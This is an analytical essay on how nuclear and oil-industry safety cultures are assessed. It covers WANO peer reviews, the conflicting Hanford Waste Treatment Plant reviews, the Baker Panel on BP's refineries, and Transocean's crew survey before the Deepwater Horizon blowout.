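American utilities founded INPO in 1979, after the Three Mile Island accident, and operators around the world founded WANO in 1989, after Chernobyl. WANO began its peer reviews in 1991, modelling them on INPO's programme. *Reflections on the WANO Peer Review Process* (Wahlström, Wilpert and Rollenhagen, 2003) describes how the reviews worked at the time. It relies on WANO documents and conversations with WANO staff, so it probably reflects WANO's intentions for the process better than a sceptical host's experience of it.

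A host plant requests the review, and WANO assembles a team of people who do similar jobs at other plants. Their employers lend them, and WANO covers only their direct costs. The peers spend most of their time watching work and interviewing staff. They bring their observations to the whole team, which challenges each one by asking "so what?" The team groups the observations that pass this test into findings and recommendations, and the team leader softens blunt wording.

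The report goes to the manager of the host plant, whom WANO treats as the customer. Everyone involved keeps the results confidential. WANO collects general lessons from the reviews in a report that only its members can read.

When a report is confidential, the pressure to act on it has to come from something other than publicity. In the United States, INPO rates each plant, and at an annual meeting chief executives learn how their competitors' plants were rated. A poor rating is embarrassing, and the other executives have reason to care because a serious accident at one plant would hurt them all. The industry's mutual insurer also considers the ratings when it sets premiums, which makes a poor rating expensive. Wahlström and colleagues acknowledge that a plant may agree to a WANO review because of mounting pressure, and they warn that the review can become "an empty exercise" if the host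 isn't committed to it.

American operators also have guidance for assessing their own culture. The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade association, wrote a guideline called NEI 09-07. A June 2009 draft, available from the NRC, covers third-party assessments and who should join an assessment team, and includes a sample procedure for monitoring culture. The revised version, *Fostering a Healthy Nuclear Safety Culture* (2014), draws on experience of the monitoring process from across the industry. INPO's *Traits of a Healthy Nuclear Safety Culture* describes the behaviour expected in a healthy culture at each level, from executives down, and cross-references the NRC's and IAEA's terms.

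### What peers notice and what they miss

The main argument for using peers as reviewers is that they know the job. A reviewer who has managed a maintenance crew can tell whether an untidy workshop is a temporary nuisance or a sign that the crew is falling behind. The reviewer may also have tried the host's approach at their own plant and abandoned it. Staff can discuss practical obstacles with a peer without first explaining how a plant works.

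Peers also take what they learn back to their own plants. Wahlström and colleagues describe this as an additional benefit of a review, whose main purpose is to find weaknesses at the host plant. It takes little extra effort because the visit is happening anyway. The IAEA encourages this exchange by inviting future hosts to send someone on another plant's mission first. Consultants can also carry ideas from one client to the next, but they have no plant of their own in which to try them.

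However, reviewers whose own plants may be reviewed next have a reason to be lenient, and Wahlström and colleagues say that a team needs enough integrity to resist shortcuts taken "in a willingness to please". IAEA staff lead the OSART teams, which should help because the IAEA has no plants of its own to be reviewed. Outsiders cannot read WANO's reports, so it is hard to know how often peers are lenient with a host plant.

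The risk that peers share the host's blind spots was greater at WANO because its reviewers judged what they saw largely by their own experience, without an explicit model of good performance. They could also object to a sound practice because it was unfamiliar, and Wahlström and colleagues mention reviewers whose strong opinions turned out to reflect cultural bias. At Borssele, employees who had come from other industries were puzzled that colleagues did not have to answer for their actions. Someone who had spent 30 years at nuclear plants might have been less surprised. Wahlström and colleagues suggest that teams could sometimes include people who have managed safety in another industry.

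Peer reviews also tend to produce the same observations repeatedly, which is worrying because it suggests that peers are better at spotting problems than at getting them fixed. Wahlström and colleagues offer several possible reasons: the findings may be too abstract to act on, they may reflect dilemmas that have no good solution, or plants may be too busy with urgent work.

### Fukushima

In March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan and knocked out its backup power, and three reactors melted down. Operators and officials had widely assumed that an accident on this scale could not happen in Japan, a belief similar to the "We are safe" attitude that reviewers later found at Borssele. According to the IAEA, investigations found that the lack of a strong safety culture contributed significantly to the accident.

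The Fukushima Daiichi accident came 20 years after WANO began its reviews. In 2003 WANO expected every operating nuclear plant to have hosted at least one by 2005. If it met that target, peers had visited Fukushima Daiichi at least once before the tsunami. Either they did not identify the plant's weakness against flooding, or they identified it and their report did not lead to adequate protection. Outsiders cannot tell which happened because the report is sealed. Fixing the first failure would mean changing who is on the team or what it examines, and fixing the second would mean giving someone the power to insist on action.

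The Fukushima accident only partly tests the case for peer reviewers. WANO's reviewers concentrated on how people did their work, and an experienced operator can watch a shift handover without learning what height of wave the sea wall was designed for. SCART's guidelines explicitly excluded plant design. A behavioural scientist might have noticed that staff considered a severe accident unthinkable, but showing that they were wrong would have required a tsunami expert. Fukushima therefore suggests that the scope of a review can matter as much as the choice between peers and outsiders.

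### The argument over confidential reports

Defenders of confidentiality argue that it makes people more honest, because a plant manager who expects the findings to be published will prepare staff for the visit and dispute every criticism. Wahlström and colleagues regard confidentiality as crucial to learning from a review. They observe that the IAEA's reports, which often become public, tend to be quite diplomatic. They also fear that publication would turn reviews into a way of reassuring the public and lead plants or reviewing organisations to compete for good results.

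These concerns are serious, but the record doesn't show that publication prevents frank criticism. The Borssele report, now public, describes a lack of trust between managers and says that some senior managers were confident about operational safety despite their lack of experience. WANO's leaders soften their wording too, even though WANO's reports are secret. Wahlström and colleagues themselves mention a 1990s review of Ontario Hydro's nuclear plants, after which the Canadian company shut several of them down for long periods. The company put the full text of the review online. After a 1992 incident at Sweden's Barsebäck plant, the country's major nuclear utilities also had outsiders review them and published the results.

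These examples are few and unusual, and even a blunt public report might have been blunter in private. But secrecy prevents people who live near a plant from finding out what reviewers thought of it, and prevents researchers from checking whether low-rated plants go on to have more accidents or whether peers are lenient. If a manager ignores a finding, only people inside the system can object. Defenders can reply that chief executives and insurers can apply pressure better than the public can, because they understand the findings and can penalize a poor result. That is plausible for American plants, but those executives and insurers also share an interest in keeping bad news private.

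Reviewers can protect the people they interview without hiding their conclusions. The Borssele report quotes opinions and survey results without attaching workers' names. Wahlström and colleagues accept that some summary information may have to be public, as long as the details stay confidential. A reasonable arrangement would be to publish the findings, the recommendations and what the host did about them, while keeping interview notes within the team.

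This could still discourage some operators from inviting reviewers, especially those with the most to hide. The Dutch approach reduces that risk for the general safety review because the regulator requested it, but EPZ itself chose to have the culture assessment.

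## The Hanford waste plant: one site assessed by differently staffed teams

Four teams examined the safety culture of a single construction project at Hanford, a nuclear site in Washington state, within about a year and a half, and reached conflicting conclusions. Because they all assessed the same project, these different kinds of team are easier to compare than teams that each visited a different plant.

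The US Department of Energy is building the Waste Treatment Plant at Hanford to turn radioactive waste from plutonium production into glass. In 2010, about 53 million gallons of this waste lay in underground tanks, some of which had only a single wall and could leak. Bechtel was the main contractor and URS its major subcontractor, and the department supervised them through its local Office of River Protection. The plant was priced at more than $12 billion and was over half complete, although engineers were still working out many details of the design.

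### The engineer who objected

One unsolved problem was how to keep the waste mixed inside the plant's tanks. If mixing fails, flammable gas can build up, or fissile material can settle at the bottom and start a chain reaction. The Department of Energy's *Independent Review of Nuclear Safety Culture at the Hanford Site* (2010) reports that the department had offered Bechtel a fee for closing 28 technical issues, including this one, by the end of June 2010. Managers later declared the mixing issue closed, although it did not fully meet the closure criteria and some questions needed more testing.

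Walter Tamosaitis, an engineering manager at URS, raised concerns about mixing at a project meeting on 1 July 2010. Managers removed him from the project the next day. According to EHS Today's *Safety Board Says Hanford Site Has 'Atmosphere Adverse' to Safety* (2011), he had questioned whether Bechtel had met a contract milestone that earned it a multimillion-dollar bonus. On 16 July he wrote to the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, saying that he had lost his position for raising safety issues and that the project's safety culture had failed. The Board is an independent federal agency that oversees the department's defence nuclear sites and can recommend changes but not order them.

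### The department's review of 2010

Two weeks later, the department's clean-up office asked the department's oversight office to review the culture. The oversight office sent 14 people with experience in nuclear safety, safety management and quality assurance. They spent two weeks at the site, where they interviewed more than 250 managers and staff, read records and watched meetings. They did not run a survey or hold focus groups.

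The reviewers concluded that Bechtel had established "the framework for a strong nuclear safety culture" and that most people felt comfortable raising concerns. They found "pockets" of people who feared retaliation, and recommended that Bechtel find out how far the problem extended. They judged the culture at the Office of River Protection to be positive and improving.

The details in their report are more worrying than the summary. Some employees said managers had told them not to file a problem report without clearing it first. Staff had used the formal procedure for technical dissent once in four years, and a few interviewees said they would drop an issue rather than use it, for fear of losing their jobs. An informal "clean-out-your-drawers" exercise had uncovered nine technical issues that the official reporting systems had missed.

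The reviewers also read ten files from Bechtel's employee complaints programme. One complaint alleged that a group had been harassed for reporting low morale in the annual survey. Individual answers were anonymous, but managers received the results for each group. Bechtel had scored consistently high in these surveys since 2005, and the complaint suggests one reason to distrust those scores.

### The Board's investigation

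The Board's inquiry resembled a legal investigation more than a culture assessment. The Board's deputy general counsel led it with another lawyer and its deputy technical director. Between July 2010 and May 2011, they interviewed 45 witnesses and examined more than 30,000 pages of documents. The Board held a public hearing on the plant in October 2010 and then took sworn testimony in closed hearings about what had happened there.

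In *Safety Culture at the Waste Treatment and Immobilization Plant* (2011), known as Recommendation 2011-1, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board found that managers at both the department and its contractors discouraged technical dissent, particularly when it threatened the budget or schedule. The Board did not decide whether Tamosaitis had suffered illegal retaliation, and it found that the project already knew about the technical issues he raised. But his removal had shown colleagues what could happen to people who objected. When the Board reported in June 2011, he was still in a basement cubicle with no meaningful work.

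Some of the Board's evidence concerned specific technical decisions. Engineers estimating how much radiation could reach the public after an accident need to know how quickly radioactive particles fall to the ground. If the particles fall faster, fewer travel beyond the site and the estimated dose is lower. The department required a default speed of 1.0 centimetre per second. In July 2009 a Bechtel study had found that the correct figure for Hanford was between 0.1 and 0.3, but two senior department officials testified that nobody had shared the study with them. At the October hearing, an expert witness declined to defend the default. Several people testified that senior department managers rebuked the witness at a meeting afterwards.

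The Board kept its investigation record secret and left most witnesses' names out of the published findings. This hid their identities from the public, but probably less well from their colleagues, because few people on the project could have fit the description of a "high ranking safety expert" who felt next in line for removal after Tamosaitis.

The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board also criticised how the department ran its own review, because managers escorted employees to their interviews. Employees escorted by a manager have good reason to be careful about what they say.

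### The department's objections

The department agreed that the culture needed to improve but rejected the Board's overall verdict. In KNKX's *Hanford Safety Board Reacts to Energy Secretary Chu's Letter* (2011), the Board's chairman, Peter Winokur, said the Board believed that the plant had a failed safety culture, while the department believed that its culture was good. In a letter to staff carried by KNKX, the deputy secretary said that the department's lawyers and its oversight office, both of which he called independent, had each conducted a thorough and professional investigation. Both offices were independent of the project, but they belonged to the department whose managers the Board was criticising.

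On 22 June 2011 the department also asked for the Board's investigative files, according to *Rec. 2011-1 Safety Culture at the Waste Treatment and Immobilization Plant*, an online list of the official correspondence. The request was reasonable, since an organisation cannot easily answer an accusation based on testimony it has not read. But if the Board had handed over transcripts, witnesses would have had to trust the managers they had testified about.

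### Two teams in autumn 2011

The department ordered another review, which ran from September to December 2011. Its oversight office again led the review, but this time outside specialists assessed the safety culture, according to the Department of Energy's *Independent Oversight Assessment, Waste Treatment and Immobilization Plant* (2012). The office's own staff examined how managers dealt with safety concerns.

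The Department of Energy's *Assessment of the Nuclear Safety Culture and Management of Nuclear Safety Concerns* (2012), a briefing on the results, lists the methods used as surveys, focus groups, interviews, rating scales, observation and document review. The assessors judged the project against the NRC's nine traits and checked whether the methods produced the same findings. They found that people at both the Office of River Protection and Bechtel were reluctant to raise safety concerns, and that some Bechtel groups feared retaliation. They also concluded that the project's managers did not fully understand the current culture or how much effort it would take to improve it.

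The table compares the three government examinations.

| Examination | Team | Evidence | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Department, 2010 | 14 people from its oversight office | More than 250 interviews, documents, meetings | Framework for a strong culture, with pockets of fear |
| Board, 2010–11 | Two lawyers and a technical director | 45 witnesses, some under oath, and over 30,000 pages | Flawed culture in which managers suppressed dissent |
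| Department, 2012 | Its oversight office and outside culture specialists | Surveys, focus groups, interviews, observation, documents | Reluctance to raise concerns at the federal office and Bechtel |

Meanwhile, Bechtel had selected and paid outsiders to do its own assessment. The Independent Safety and Quality Culture Assessment Team (2011) sent its report to the Board on 1 December. In a presentation, Pfaff (2012) quotes the team's conclusion that there was "no widespread evidence of a chilled atmosphere" and none that managers suppressed dissent. The team thought that the project had trouble resolving issues on time, but that "raising issues is not a problem".

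### Why the conclusions differed

The teams disagreed partly about standards. The 2010 reviewers found that some people feared retaliation, but weighed this minority against a majority who were comfortable raising concerns. The Board listed the same finding as an example of a failed culture. Suppose that 230 of 250 interviewees (92%) are willing to raise concerns. The culture looks healthy, but if the other 20 include most of the engineers who analyse possible accidents, the project's most dangerous mistakes may go unreported.

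Scope and timing explain some of the rest. The 2010 reviewers finished collecting evidence at the site in early September, a month before the hearing that led to the rebuke. They also concentrated on the contractors and the local federal office, leaving the technical concerns to the Board and others and the retaliation claim to the department's inspector general. They therefore could not have found some of the Board's strongest evidence against the department's leadership.

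But they arrived after Tamosaitis had been removed and the 2009 study had gone unshared. The Board's investigators had ten months to follow up such events and could compare one person's sworn account with another's. For example, a senior department official confirmed under oath that the safety expert's fear of removal was justified. Two weeks of structured interviews are a poor way to establish that kind of fact, but a better way to find out how common an opinion is. Testimony from 45 witnesses cannot show that, especially in an inquiry that began with a complaint.

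The escorts probably made the 2010 results look better than they should have, though nobody can say by how much. Some employees described a fear of retaliation even with escorts present, so more employees probably felt it than told the reviewers.

The department's two reviews are easier to compare because the same office ran both. The 2010 review reported that essentially all staff at the Office of River Protection felt able to express their views on nuclear safety. The 2012 review found that the environment at River Protection was not conducive to raising concerns, although staff did not fear retaliation. The outside specialists, survey and focus groups used in 2012 may have picked up a reluctance that the 2010 interviews missed. However, River Protection had also been reorganised, and the Board's public criticism may have made staff more willing to complain. The evidence is not enough to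 separate these explanations.

Bechtel's team and the department's team were both examining the project in autumn 2011, so changes at the site cannot easily explain their disagreement. Part of it may be wording, since fear in some groups is compatible with "no widespread evidence" of it. But the department's team found reluctance to raise concerns in many Bechtel groups, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that raising issues was not a problem. The teams differed in their members and in who had chosen and paid them, so this case cannot show which difference mattered. It does show that outside assessors are not always harsher, since Bechtel's team of outsiders reached a more reassuring conclusion than a team run by the department's own oversight office.

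In a February 2012 letter, the Department of Energy (2012) accepted the findings of its latest review. The department had moved closer to the Board's position, although its assessors did not repeat the charge that managers suppressed dissent.

### The department's other sites

The Board had also asked whether the same weaknesses existed elsewhere. In its December 2011 implementation plan, the department told its oversight office to assess five other large nuclear design and construction projects. These were self-assessments for the department, though the assessors came from outside each project. In its report on the first of them, the Department of Energy noted that the oversight office had improved its ability to assess safety culture before it started.

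The department also studied its own staff, and this internal study produced uncomfortable findings. *Study Energy Department Has More Work to Do on Safety Culture* (King, 2012) reports that most employees took "safety culture" to mean industrial safety, such as preventing injuries at work. Some senior managers did not think they were directly responsible for safety, and some staff feared retaliation for raising concerns.

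The staff of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board nevertheless came to prefer outside assessors. In *Effectiveness of Actions to Improve WTP Safety Culture* (2019), they argued that managers and workers at Hanford could become too close to their own culture to see its weaknesses. They thought training could make internal assessors more competent, but advised the federal office and Bechtel not to rely mainly on self-assessment. They also encouraged Bechtel to go ahead with an assessment led by staff from Energy Northwest, which runs a nearby nuclear power plant.

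### Later reviews at Hanford

Progress was slow. In early 2014 Donna Busche, another nuclear safety expert on the project, lost her job. Carpenter (2014), an advocate for Hanford whistleblowers and so not a neutral observer, told a Senate committee in *Statement for the Record* that Busche was among the few "key personnel" whose dismissal the department had the right to approve. That June, the department published a follow-up assessment. Nartker (2014) reports that staff at the Office of River Protection still felt unable to challenge management decisions openly and questioned whether a new, more collaborative approach to Bechtel had weakened the office's independence.

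The Department of Energy assessed the plant again in its *Follow-up Assessment of Safety Culture at the Hanford Site WTP* (2015). Harvey's *WTP Improving Safety Culture, But Room For Improvement, OEA Report Says* (2015) reports that the culture had improved but needed to improve further.

The Board closed its recommendation in July 2019, eight years after issuing it. Its staff had found that the federal office and Bechtel now had working groups to monitor culture, and that managers were willing to hand over unpolished internal minutes. The share of positive answers on safety culture in the federal office's surveys had risen by 22.4 percentage points between 2013 and 2017.

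Other figures were less encouraging. The number of problem reports had fallen every year since 2015, although the project was as busy as before. Employees had filed seven anonymous reports in the latest year, compared with four in the previous two years combined. These numbers are small, but employees who trust their managers have less reason to report anonymously. The proportion of federal staff who felt they could disclose a legal violation without reprisal also fell by 5.3 percentage points between 2016 and 2017.

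The Board's staff used a much gentler method to reach their favourable conclusion than the 2011 investigation had used. They relied on documents, the organisations' own data, a week of discussions at Hanford and two later teleconferences. Officials from the department's headquarters observed the Hanford discussions in person. The Board had criticised the department for involving managers in the 2010 interviews, and its staff's 2018 discussions were open to a similar objection.

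The staff also noticed that trends in Bechtel's surveys were hard to follow. Bechtel had hired an outside organisation to design the surveys, but took over the work when the service became too expensive and then changed the questions from year to year. Department of Energy assessors examined the surveys again for *Independent Assessment of Safety Culture Survey Methods and Interpretation* (2023), which warns that the contractors lacked knowledge of survey design and analysis and could therefore miss important concerns.

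## BP's refineries and the Deepwater Horizon: two outside assessments in the oil industry

At Hanford, Bechtel chose and paid its own outside assessors and received a reassuring report. BP also paid for an outside assessment of its safety culture, after an explosion at its Texas City refinery on 23 March 2005 killed 15 people and injured more than 170. But a federal agency had told BP what kinds of assessors to appoint and what they should be able to see, and the assessors' report was severe. Five years later, about a month before the rig Deepwater Horizon exploded, its owner, the drilling contractor Transocean, hired outsiders to survey the crew.

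### The Baker Panel

The US Chemical Safety Board investigates chemical accidents and can recommend changes but not impose them. In August 2005 it was still investigating the explosion at Texas City, where two more serious incidents had occurred in the previous three weeks. In its *Urgent Recommendation* (2005), the agency called on BP's directors to commission an independent panel on safety culture and corporate oversight at the company's North American refineries. The panel was to have an outside chairperson, employee representatives, and experts from fields such as aviation and nuclear energy. BP was to fund it, give it full access to records and employees, and make its report public.

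BP agreed, and in October 2005 announced the 11 members of the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), usually called the Baker Panel after its chairman, former secretary of state James Baker. The members included a retired admiral who had run the US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme, a professor who studied the safety of complex systems, an aviation psychologist, a former member of the Chemical Safety Board and two former politicians. Three others had spent their careers in chemicals or oil refining.

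The last member, Glenn Erwin, monitored refinery safety for the United Steelworkers, which represented most hourly workers at four of BP's five US refineries. He had also worked for many years at a chemical plant in Texas City. Workers therefore had a representative among the people who wrote the findings, and California later added such a role to its refinery rules.

The panel's charter let BP comment on the report's accuracy but left the final text to the panel. It also barred the panel from assigning blame for past events or repeating the Chemical Safety Board's search for the causes of the explosion. These limits probably made managers more willing to talk, but they kept the panel from examining who had made particular decisions. In *Statement from Carolyn W. Merritt, Chairman and CEO, U.S. Chemical Safety Board*, Merritt thanked BP for funding the panel and called its work thorough,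 independent and credible.

### Interviews, survey and access

The panel concentrated on process safety, which means preventing leaks, fires and explosions, rather than personal safety, which covers accidents such as falls. A refinery can be good at one and bad at the other, because handrails and hard hats don't stop a tower from overfilling.

During 2006 the panel and its staff interviewed more than 700 people. They chose hourly employees from lists that BP and the union compiled together, except at Cherry Point in Washington state, which had no union, so BP compiled the list alone. Neither BP nor the union sent anyone to the hourly employees' interviews, but company lawyers attended those with corporate managers and with each refinery's senior leaders. The panel thought both of these groups were candid, but the lawyers' presence raises the same doubt about candor as the escorts at Hanford.

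The panel wrote its own survey because it could not find one about process safety. The questionnaire had 65 statements, including one that workers "don't bother to report minor process-related incidents". People could agree, disagree or say they did not know. To protect anonymity, the panel promised not to prepare results for any group of fewer than 15 people. A video with messages from Baker, from the head of the Chemical Safety Board and from the union's president encouraged people to take part. In all, 7,451 of 10,298 employees and contractors (72%) answered.

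| Refinery | Hourly workers and contractors interviewed | Managers, supervisors and professionals interviewed | Survey response | Panel's view of trust and openness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carson | 60 | 88 | 67% | Generally positive |
| Cherry Point | 75 | 45 | 74% | Very positive |
| Texas City | 91 | 88 | 76% | Not established, but improving |
| Toledo | 58 | 68 | 71% | Not established |
| Whiting | 76 | 60 | 65% | Not established, but improving |

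The refinery with the best verdict was the one where BP alone had drawn up the list of hourly employees. The verdict may still be right, and the survey provided some check on it because the whole workforce could answer. But a random draw from the staff list would have ruled out this coincidence.

Nobody had used the questionnaire before, so the panel could not tell whether BP's refineries were worse than other companies' or whether they were improving. It had to set its own thresholds for a bad score, and it thought a statement deserved more attention from managers when negative answers approached 20%, and particular attention above 25%. The panel reasoned that a potential explosion calls for a stricter standard than an ordinary staff survey, where 75% positive answers might look good. It acknowledged that no definitive guidance existed on where to set the thresholds.

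Technical consultants checked the refineries' equipment and records. Teams of five or six people spent two weeks at each refinery except Texas City, where the explosion had happened. BP was already paying another firm to audit that refinery under a settlement with the federal workplace safety regulator, and it asked the panel to use that firm's work to avoid disruption. The panel agreed to rely on the firm's work there, provided that the firm had unrestricted access and that the panel's consultants could watch and do extra checks.

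BP also did not give the panel the full access that the Chemical Safety Board had asked for. The panel and its staff reviewed more than 340,000 pages, but BP withheld legally privileged documents, some emails, most personnel records and a small number of papers it considered sensitive. The panel's staff had no way to challenge the claims of privilege. BP described some of the sensitive papers orally, and these were largely about pay, budgets and other commercial matters. The panel later reported that it lacked enough information to conclude whether BP had ever deliberately withheld money from safety work to cut costs. This was the subject on which the panel most needed to see original documents, though the missing papers might not have settled the question.

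### What BP's own audits missed

The Baker Panel found significant weaknesses in process safety culture at all five refineries, including tolerance of serious departures from safe practice. BP had treated falling injury rates as a sign that its processes were safe. It had also audited its refineries for years, and the panel wanted to know why those audits had not alerted the company to these weaknesses.

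One reason was that the auditors mainly checked whether a refinery complied with the law and had the required management systems in place. The panel saw no sign that BP used audits to find out whether those systems worked, or how a refinery compared with the best in the industry. For example, an auditor who only checks that a refinery has the required pipe inspection programme will be satisfied even if half the inspections are a year late.

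The panel was also concerned about BP's reliance on internal auditors, the auditors' qualifications, the scope of their work and how little review their findings received. Replacing employees with outsiders would have fixed only the first problem, and an outside firm using the same checklist would have missed the same things.

Even accurate audit findings often did not lead to lasting fixes. BP corrected many faults promptly, but the panel found the same ones in successive audits, which suggested that refineries were repairing individual defects without addressing the causes. Overdue equipment inspections and tests were an especially clear example.

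Senior executives may not have known how each refinery was performing, because BP combined its figures as they moved up the company. The figures that reached the head of refining and marketing no longer showed each refinery separately. If four of five equal-sized refineries have done 98% of their inspections and the fifth has done 60%, the combined figure is about 90%, which hides how far behind the fifth is. The panel could not always tell whether executives had lacked the information or had received it and not responded effectively.

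In March 2006, the panel's consultants found a fault in the pressure relief equipment at BP's Whiting refinery in Indiana. Some of the refinery's towers had rupture disks, thin plates that sit beneath a pressure relief valve and burst when the pressure below gets too high. If pressure builds up between the disk and the valve, it pushes back on the disk and may stop it from bursting when it should. The consultants found pressure in that space on one tower. Operators had recorded the readings every quarter, and every log from the previous two years showed too much pressure at seven of the eight disks. The consultants told the refinery's managers at once, and BP quickly corrected the fault. An auditor who checked only that the logs existed and were complete would have found nothing wrong.

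### The monitor and the limits of the remit

The panel recommended that BP's board hire an independent monitor for at least five years to report annually on progress, and that the board itself report publicly. According to Fox News' *Report cites unsafe conditions at BP refineries before deadly Texas City explosion*, BP's chief executive, John Browne, accepted the recommendations, including the monitor, but gave no timetable for the changes.

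In 2007 the board appointed Duane Wilson, a retired ConocoPhillips executive who had sat on the panel. He knew refineries and the panel's recommendations, so he could start work quickly. But he was assessing the effects of advice he had helped to write. A newcomer would have been freer to conclude that BP had followed the advice and that it had not worked.

Both the panel and the monitor dealt only with BP's American refineries. After Texas City, BP developed a stronger company-wide system for managing major risks. The Chemical Safety Board's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016) found that this system had not benefited Macondo, the well that BP was drilling in the Gulf of Mexico with the Deepwater Horizon. It also found that BP and Transocean were still concentrating on personal safety rather than on preventing major accidents. The Baker Panel, which had not been asked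 to look at drilling, had made the same criticism of the refineries three years before the blowout.

### The crew survey of March 2010

Transocean owned the Deepwater Horizon and BP leased it. On 20 April 2010, gas from the Macondo well reached the rig and exploded, killing 11 people and injuring 17. Months earlier, after four fatal accidents, Transocean had hired Lloyd's Register to review safety culture in its North American division. Lloyd's Register inspects ships and advises on risk, and is separate from the Lloyd's insurance market. It told Energy Voice that it had received the commission in November 2009.

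The review covered four rigs and Transocean's Houston headquarters. Two inspectors visited the Deepwater Horizon from 12 to 16 March, according to the law firm Parker Waichman's summary of *New York Times* coverage. They held focus groups and private interviews with at least 40 Transocean workers. Transocean chose and paid the assessors, and the reports were confidential.

Much of what the reviewers found was favourable. In the passages that the Chemical Safety Board quotes, they described a strong team culture, considerable trust between crews and a rig that was "relatively strong in many of the core aspects of safety management". Almost everyone felt able to raise safety concerns and expected action if the problem could be solved on the rig, but workers thought they had little influence over divisional or corporate decisions.

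Press coverage in July 2010 gave a very different impression of the same review. Chernoff (2010) reported in *Study*, for CNN, that workers feared reprisals, particularly for reporting dropped objects. Only 46.3% felt they could report, without reprisal, actions of their own that had created a risk, such as forgetting something or damaging equipment, according to the World Socialist Web Site (2010), quoting the *New York Times*.

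The two sets of findings are compatible because they concern different questions. A worker may be happy to report a faulty valve but terrified of admitting to dropping a wrench from the derrick. Both kinds of report matter, and a company that receives only the first kind will learn little about the mistakes its workers make.

Energy Voice reports that about 54% of workers on the Deepwater Horizon feared reprisals, compared with 43% across the four rigs. The 54% appears to count everyone outside the 46.3%, so it may include people who were undecided. The sample was also small. The 46.3% matches 19 workers out of 41, and in a group of that size one person changes the result by more than two percentage points.

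Other evidence supports the view that the company punished mistakes. Nearly 40% of workers on the four rigs said that managers usually investigated past problems just to find someone to blame. Britain's Health and Safety Executive had inspected four of Transocean's North Sea rigs in 2009. SHP's *Blame culture prominent on Transocean rigs* reports that the inspectors praised training and communication but warned of a culture of "discipline, blame and zero tolerance". Because they were government officials inspecting different rigs, their findings lend some support to the contractor's survey in the Gulf.

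Transocean had also commissioned an assessment of the Deepwater Horizon's equipment. The Bend Bulletin's *Workers on doomed rig voiced concern on safety* (2010) reports that at least 26 components and systems were in bad or poor condition. Nobody had fully inspected key parts of the blowout preventer, the stack of valves meant to seal a well in an emergency, since 2000, although guidelines called for an inspection every three to five years. Overdue maintenance is also evidence about culture. Some workers had told the culture reviewers that drilling took priority over planned maintenance, and the equipment report suggests they were right.

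The Chemical Safety Board criticised the culture review for depending too much on what people said. The crew had praised THINK, Transocean's method for planning jobs and their risks, but investigators found that the company had not properly implemented its planning and risk procedures at Macondo. The crew also judged the rig's safety by how rarely injuries kept people off work, which is a poor guide to the risk of a blowout. The reviewers could have tested the crew's confidence in THINK by following some jobs from the written plan to the work itself.

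The review probably came too late to help in any case. The summary for the North American division is dated 2 July 2010, more than ten weeks after the explosion. The inspectors may have briefed managers earlier, but they visited only five weeks before the blowout, which left very little time to change how a company treats people who report mistakes.

After the blowout, BP commissioned another assessment of its culture from Kathleen Sutcliffe. She wrote it as an expert report for the federal court hearing the oil spill cases, where BP needed a good result. She concluded in 2011 that BP had created "a well elaborated safety culture", citing its regular reflection on incidents and its efforts to learn from them. The Chemical Safety Board accepted that she had identified real strengths but objected that she had not assessed whether BP followed its risk management policies at Macondo.

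### Whether culture scores predict safety

The Deepwater Horizon survey took place shortly before the blowout, but one rig cannot settle whether such surveys predict accidents, just as Snorre Alpha could not. The rig's results were also mixed. It scored worse on fear of reprisals than the average of the four rigs. If each rig contributed equally to the overall 43%, the other three averaged about 39%. But the crew's favourable answers would have suggested a lower risk of an accident.

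A better test compares many sites using the same questions. Morrow, Koves and Barnes (2014), in *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance in U.S. nuclear power operations*, did this with a survey of almost 2,900 people at 63 nuclear power sites, nearly every such site in the United States. They compared each site's average answers with measures of plant performance from the same period and from later. Sites with better scores tended to perform better, but the correlations were generally modest and varied with the part of culture and the measure of performance.

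With only 63 sites, a correlation has to reach about 0.25 to be statistically significant by the usual standard. Comparing several aspects of culture with several performance measures will also produce a few correlations of that size by chance. Even a correlation of 0.4 would leave 84% of the variation between sites unexplained.

The direction of cause is also uncertain. A plant that has had a bad year, with unplanned shutdowns and inspectors on site, is likely to have gloomier staff. Comparing scores with later performance reduces this problem but does not remove it, because a troubled plant often stays troubled for years. No American reactor had a severe accident in the period, so the study could test only whether scores were associated with lesser problems. Those may be a poor guide to disasters, as injury rates were at Texas City and Macondo, although unplanned reactor shutdowns are more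 closely related to the main hazard than minor injuries on a drilling rig are. People who worked for the NRC and INPO wrote the study. Both organizations knew the data well but had already committed themselves to the idea that culture matters.

This evidence justifies examining a site more closely when its score is poor, but it is far too weak to justify certifying a site as safe because its score is good, or to establish how many negative answers are too many. The Baker Panel's 20% and 25% thresholds were sensible judgements, but they were not based on accident data.

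### Who may audit an offshore operator

Before Macondo, American offshore operators did not have to adopt a safety and environmental management system, a set of written procedures for assessing hazards, controlling changes and investigating incidents. In October 2010 the government made such systems compulsory and required audits of them. At first operators could use outside auditors or their own "designated and qualified" staff.

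The regulator, now the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement, asked the National Academies for advice on judging whether the systems worked, and their committee reported in 2012. The fourth volume of the Chemical Safety Board's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016) recounts the committee's main warning, that penalising operators for missing paperwork would encourage a culture of compliance and discourage one of safety. The committee wanted auditors to watch operations, talk to workers and managers offshore and on land, and look for proof that companies had corrected earlier faults.

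The committee also preferred a qualified internal audit team to an external one, as long as the internal team was truly independent of the operation it examined. An internal team has inside knowledge, can return between audits, and keeps what it learns within the company. However, the Baker Panel had criticized BP's reliance on internal auditors, and an outside committee can't easily tell which companies' auditors are truly independent.

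The regulator's revised rule, which took effect in June 2013, ended the option of an internal audit and required operators to use accredited audit firms. Only the leader of the audit team had to come from the outside firm, so the operator's own employees could fill other places. The operator hires the firm, which sends the regulator a plan 30 days before the audit. The regulator may change the list of facilities the auditors will visit, so an operator cannot be sure of showing them only its best platforms. After the audit, the regulator receives the findings and the operator's plan for correcting each deficiency, including the name of the person responsible, and it can check that the corrections are made.

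The regulator's review of the first round of audits, from 2011 to 2013, confirmed the committee's fears about paperwork. Some reports were little more than completed checklists, which made it hard to judge whether the systems worked. The round shows the kind of report auditors produce when the questions concern compliance, whoever employs them. It isn't evidence that accredited outsiders do badly, because most of it took place before the revised rule.

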